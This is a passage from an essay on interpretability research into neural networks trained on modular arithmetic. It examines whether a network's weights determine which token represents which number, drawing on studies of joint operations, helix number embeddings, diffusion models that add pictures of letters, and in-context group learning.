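$$ua+ub=u(a+b),\qquad (ua)(ub)=u^2(ab),\qquad (ua)^2+(ub)^2=u^2(a^2+b^2)$$

Modulo 7, the inputs 2 and 3 have sum 5 and product 6. Tripling both inputs gives 6 and 2, which have sum 1 and product 5. The new sum is three times the old one, and the new product is twice the old one, since 3² is 2 modulo 7. Only a convention that matches output 1 of the multiplication task with input token 1 would rule out this reading, and the weights do not contain that convention.

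Training also remains symmetric. If we rearrange the embedding rows and the addition outputs according to u, and the outputs of the other two tasks according to u², we get the same losses in a different order. Under the conditions given for addition alone, training is therefore equally likely to produce any of the 96 rearranged networks.

Separate outputs would not preserve the symmetry if one operation combined a product with a single input, as ab + b does. Relabelling turns ab + b into u²ab + ub. When a = −1, the original expression is 0 for every b, but the relabelled one is ub(1 − u), which is 0 for every b only if u = 1.

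### What networks learn from several operations

In the earliest of these experiments, which used shared answers, Furuta and colleagues also trained transformers on addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 97 together, with one embedding, one unembedding and a special token for each operation. The networks learned all three operations but needed more than the 30% of pairs that was enough for each operation alone. Accuracy rose more slowly on multiplication than on addition or subtraction.

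The token table of such a network over all three operations has no automorphism except the identity. The argument that training makes all frequencies equally likely therefore fails, and some frequencies could appear more often than others. The study used three random seeds per experiment, too few to detect such a difference.

The embedding of the jointly trained networks had a few strong frequencies, as for addition, on top of a mostly cosine background across all frequencies, as for multiplication. Furuta and colleagues call this a "Pareto-optimal" representation, meaning that the networks could not do better on one operation without doing worse on another. A simpler description, based on the discrete-log account, would be that each embedding row gives a token's position on some circles for addition and on others for multiplication. The flat background would come from the multiplication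 circles, but nobody has yet checked this by reordering the tokens of these networks.

A network can hold both kinds of circle at once. At modulus 97, the size of the Gauss sums mentioned earlier implies that any addition wave and any multiplication wave have an overlap of 1/√96, or about 0.10, where identical waves score 1 and unrelated waves score 0. Later weights can therefore extract either kind with little interference from the other.

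If the circuits are separate in this way, there may be no hidden state that is used in both operations. An addition circuit alone would still allow 96 assignments, and a multiplication circuit whose circle holds the whole group would allow 32. Only the embedding and unembedding would connect the two circuits, by giving each token a position on both kinds of circle. This favours the view that those weights determine which operation the network represents, at least over a version of structuralism based only on hidden states.

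Sharing is more likely if one operation is a step in another. For example, x² + y² equals (x + y)² − 2xy, so a network could compute the sum first and then square it. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, looked for such reuse in two-layer transformers trained modulo 97. The method has four steps:

1. Take the changes in the attention weights over 20 consecutive training steps and find the few directions that account for most of the movement.
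2. Push the trained weights slightly along one of these directions.
3. Measure how much the network's internal state changes for each input pair, and average over pairs with the same answer.
4. Break the resulting pattern into waves.

In networks trained on addition alone, a single frequency dominated the pattern. The same was true of multiplication once Xu put the answers in discrete-log order. For x² + y², no single wave fitted, and combinations of additive and multiplicative features explained only 16% of the pattern. When one network learned all three operations, the pattern for x² + y² became more like the one for addition. Xu takes this as evidence that the network reuses parts of its mechanism for addition.

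The measurements do not show that the network computes x + y and then squares it, though that is a reasonable reading. Even if it did, reusing that state would not by itself remove the symmetry. The three tasks have separate outputs, so the relabelling by u and u² would still work.

The operation ab + b would be a better test, because its algebra allows only one assignment. Furuta and colleagues found that networks trained on it had features of both addition and multiplication, and that joint training with addition helped them generalise. The researchers did not work out the circuit, so it is still unknown whether the networks use the same states for the product and the sum.

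The studies also disagree about which operation a network learns first. Furuta and colleagues found multiplication slowest. Xu lists step 17,900 for addition, 24,800 for multiplication and 30,500 for x² + y². But *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that multiplication consistently came before addition across several seeds and weight-decay strengths. Multiplication does not seem especially slow when a network learns it alone. Using the settings Nanda and colleagues had used for addition, Nguyen saw the jump in generalisation between 9,000 and 14,000 passes through the data, close to the 10,000 or so for addition. The order in joint training probably depends on design details, so it is poor evidence that one operation is more basic to the network than another.

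### Order, size and language models

Order removes the symmetry even more directly than multiplication. The only relabelling that keeps the numbers 0 to 6 in order from smallest to largest is the one that leaves them all unchanged. If we arrange the numbers in a circle and only require neighbours to stay neighbours, multiplication by 1 and by −1 are both still allowed.

Language models receive information about number order because people use the same number tokens to count, compare prices and give dates. These models also mostly add without wrapping round, and ordinary addition has very little symmetry. A relabelling of the integers that preserves sums must send each n to n times the new label of 1, and it can reach every integer only if that label is 1 or −1. Without the negative numbers, the label must be 1, which leaves every number unchanged.

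Periodic structure nevertheless appears in the number embeddings of pretrained language models. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found it, including Zhou and colleagues (2024) and Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025). The evidence on how the models calculate is more mixed. The paper also cites one study that finds models fine-tuned on arithmetic rely on symbolic patterns, and another that finds a particular kind of training produces Fourier representations of numbers.

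A circle with period 10 records only the last digit of a number, so on its own it has the four automorphisms of addition modulo 10. For example, 8 + 5 ends in 3, and tripling each digit modulo 10 gives 4 + 5 = 9, which is three times 3. Carrying breaks this symmetry because whether a sum carries depends on the sizes of the digits, and multiplication by 3, 7 or 9 changes those sizes. The sum 8 + 5 carries a 1 into the next column, but 4 + 5 does not. A circuit that computes both the last digit and the carry correctly for every pair of digits is compatible with only one of the four assignments.

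Size can also enter the embedding itself. Imagine a helix on which each number has a position round a circle of period 10 and a height equal to its value:

$$n\ \longmapsto\ \left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{10},\ n\right)$$

The height, unlike the circle, shows whether a step from one number to the next is 1 or 3. Other features help less. For example, Todd and colleagues mention that the embedding of "108" can encode that the number is even, but every automorphism of addition modulo 10 sends even numbers to even numbers, so knowing which tokens are even rules out none of the four assignments.

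For a model with a representation like the helix, the dispute about which state stands for 1 largely disappears. A structuralist can point to the heights on the helix, and someone who thinks use determines what a state represents can point to the texts in which people count and compare. The question of the wider target remains, since the number 3 in a sentence may count apples or days, but the answer is usually clear from the surrounding words. Networks trained only on modular sums lack both the heights and the surrounding words.

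### Encodings that make some numbers alike

An encoding can make some numbers closer to each other than others without using words. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose inputs are shifted copies of a list x of p numbers. The encoding of a number a is x with its entries moved round by a places. The network receives the encodings of a and b and must produce the encoding of a + b. If x has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, this is the one-hot encoding.

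In their experiment, p was 20 and the pattern consisted of three cosine waves, with sizes 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. These sizes are Fourier coefficients, and the pattern they describe is

$$x_j=\cos\frac{2\pi j}{20}+\tfrac12\cos\frac{2\pi\cdot 3j}{20}+\tfrac14\cos\frac{2\pi\cdot 5j}{20}$$

The network had 18 squaring neurons and very small starting weights. It learned frequency 1 first, then 3, then 5. According to the paper's theory, the force that pulls an unused neuron towards a frequency grows with the cube of the wave's size, so halving the size makes the force eight times weaker. The theory also predicts that the loss starts at 6.56 and falls to 1.56 with the first frequency, 0.31 with the second and 0 with the third.

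Addition modulo 20 has eight automorphisms, including multiplication by 3, which takes frequency 1 to frequency 3. One-hot training would treat these two frequencies alike, but this encoding makes frequency 1 come first. Of the eight automorphisms, only multiplication by 1 and by −1 preserve the distances between encoded numbers. The formula for x gives squared distances of 4.3 between numbers one apart, 12.9 between numbers two apart and 52.5 between numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

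The training loss in this experiment is half the squared distance between the network's output and the correct encoding. Unlike the loss in the experiments behind the debate about near misses, it therefore depends on which wrong answer the network gives. An output that encodes a number one place off has a loss of 2.1, and one that encodes the opposite number has a loss of 26. Structure and training both give a reason to count closeness here, and the same two assignments remain in either case.

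However, the designers chose which numbers would be close. If they had put the three waves at frequencies 3, 9 and 5 instead, each token a would have received the pattern that belonged to 3a, with its entries reordered. The network would have faced the same problem with the tokens renamed, and it would have learned frequency 3 first. We could tell from its weights which tokens are neighbours, but not whether neighbouring tokens stand for numbers that differ by 1 or by 7, the inverse of 3 modulo 20. To work out the numbers, we would still have to assume that the designers made consecutive numbers alike.

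Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extend the theory to any finite group and to sequences of more than two elements. They prove that two-layer networks with vanishingly small starting weights learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how strongly each representation is present in the encoding. In a one-hot encoding, this strength depends only on the size of the representation's matrices, so the two three-dimensional representations of A₅ are equally strong. Another encoding could favour one of them, which would remove the outer automorphisms that exchange them but could leave all 60 inner automorphisms.

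Longer sequences do not remove any automorphisms, because a relabelling that preserves the product of two elements also preserves the product of any number of them. But sequences can remove the freedom to shift labels by a constant. Suppose one network adds both two and three numbers, with the same embedding for every position and the same unembedding for every length. Adding s to each input label raises a sum of two numbers by 2s and a sum of three by 3s. A single relabelling of the answers can match both shifts only if s is 0.

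Some networks also use each result as the input to the next step. Marchetti and colleagues construct recurrent networks that combine k elements in k steps, and deeper networks that combine neighbouring pairs in about log k layers. For the same task, a two-layer network needs a width that grows exponentially with k. In the recurrent design, the state for a partial result has to work as an input. This helps distinguish addition from subtraction, as feeding answers back in as tokens does, but it does not determine which element is 1.

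### Adding with pictures of letters

The inputs can also be pictures. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to add modulo 23. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image step by step. Handwritten letters from A to W stand for the numbers 0 to 22, so given pictures of C (2) and D (3), the model should draw an F (5).

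In the simplest version, each letter always appears as the same picture. The model was trained on 90% of the pairs and showed grokking. Its attention layer contained waves at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9, and the next stage contained products of those waves. Because the output is an image, Kim and colleagues could not read the answer directions from an unembedding. They estimated the directions from the model's activations when it received the correct picture. The activations along those directions matched the addition formulas for cosine and sine.

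All 22 automorphisms of addition modulo 23 remain symmetries when letters encode the numbers. If each letter stands for three times its usual number, C and D change from 2 and 3 to 6 and 9, and F changes from 5 to 15, which is still their sum. The alphabet has an order, but the training task doesn't use it.

Pictures of letters weaken the argument that training treats all frequencies alike. One-hot vectors all differ from one another equally, but an O looks more like a Q than like an M, so some frequencies might be easier to learn. Any such preference would come from the shapes of the letters and the designers' choice of which letter stands for which number, so it would not be evidence of which letter is really 1.

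This experiment is awkward for the view that the operation is whatever the token table lists, because the model has no output tokens. A separate image classifier has to identify the letter in each picture before anyone can write down a table. In another version, each letter has 256 pictures, and the model seems to calculate early in the process and refine the letter's appearance later. Supporters of the view can define the operation on classes of pictures, but they then rely on a classifier outside the model to separate the classes.

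### Tokens that change their meaning

Todd and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which a token stands for a different element in each training sequence. Their vocabulary has 16 letters, an equals sign and a comma. For every sequence, a program picks one or more groups, assigns their elements to letters at random, and writes out 200 products, such as "kb = i". The training groups are the cyclic groups with 3 to 10 elements and the symmetry groups of the triangle, square and pentagon. A four-layer transformer learned to complete the products almost perfectly, and it did nearly as well on eight-element groups it had never seen.

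Here training is symmetric under every renaming of the letters, not just automorphisms. All 16! renamings (about 21 trillion) leave the distribution of training sequences unchanged, so a letter's embedding cannot encode which group element the letter stands for.

The analysis revealed several strategies that use only the products already in the sequence, but no circles. One attention head copies the answer if the same product has appeared before in either order, and does so in more than 97% of cases even when that answer is wrong. Another strategy is to recognise when one of the two letters is the identity and answer with the other letter.

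The remaining strategy is elimination. Suppose a three-element group uses the letters p, k and m, and the sequence already contains kp = k and kk = m. To complete km, the network starts with the letters that have appeared together with k or m, which are p, k and m. In a group, k gives a different result with each partner, so the answer cannot be k or m and must be p.

This reasoning doesn't determine whether k is 1 or 2. If k is 1 and m is 2, the products are 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2, and the answer is 1 + 2 = 0. If k is 2 and m is 1, the products are 2 + 0 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 1, and the answer is 2 + 1 = 0. All six equations hold modulo 3. Copying and recognising the identity don't require a choice either, because every automorphism preserves repeated products and maps the identity to itself.

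Todd and colleagues tested elimination by transplanting parts of the network's internal state from one sequence to another. A 16-dimensional part of the final attention output encoded which letters belong to the group, and transplanting it changed the answer as predicted in 99.8% of cases. These states thus carry information about which letters are candidates and do not seem to represent group elements.

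This account is incomplete. On problems that copying could not solve, identity recognition, elimination and the associative rule could together have produced 84.7% of the answers, averaged over sequence lengths, while the network got 87.3% right. The network solved only about 60% of the problems designed to require the associative rule, so it uses that rule only partially. Some of the unexplained correct answers might involve states for particular elements.

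This network is a clear exception to the view that embeddings determine the operation, because it uses the same embeddings for many different groups and the sequence determines which table applies. The feedback in training doesn't select an assignment either, since it rewards the right letter under every reading. The network fits best with the view that there is no choice among automorphisms left to make, because its known strategies work without choosing one. It supports that view less strongly for networks with fixed tokens, because they do give each element its own place on a circle.
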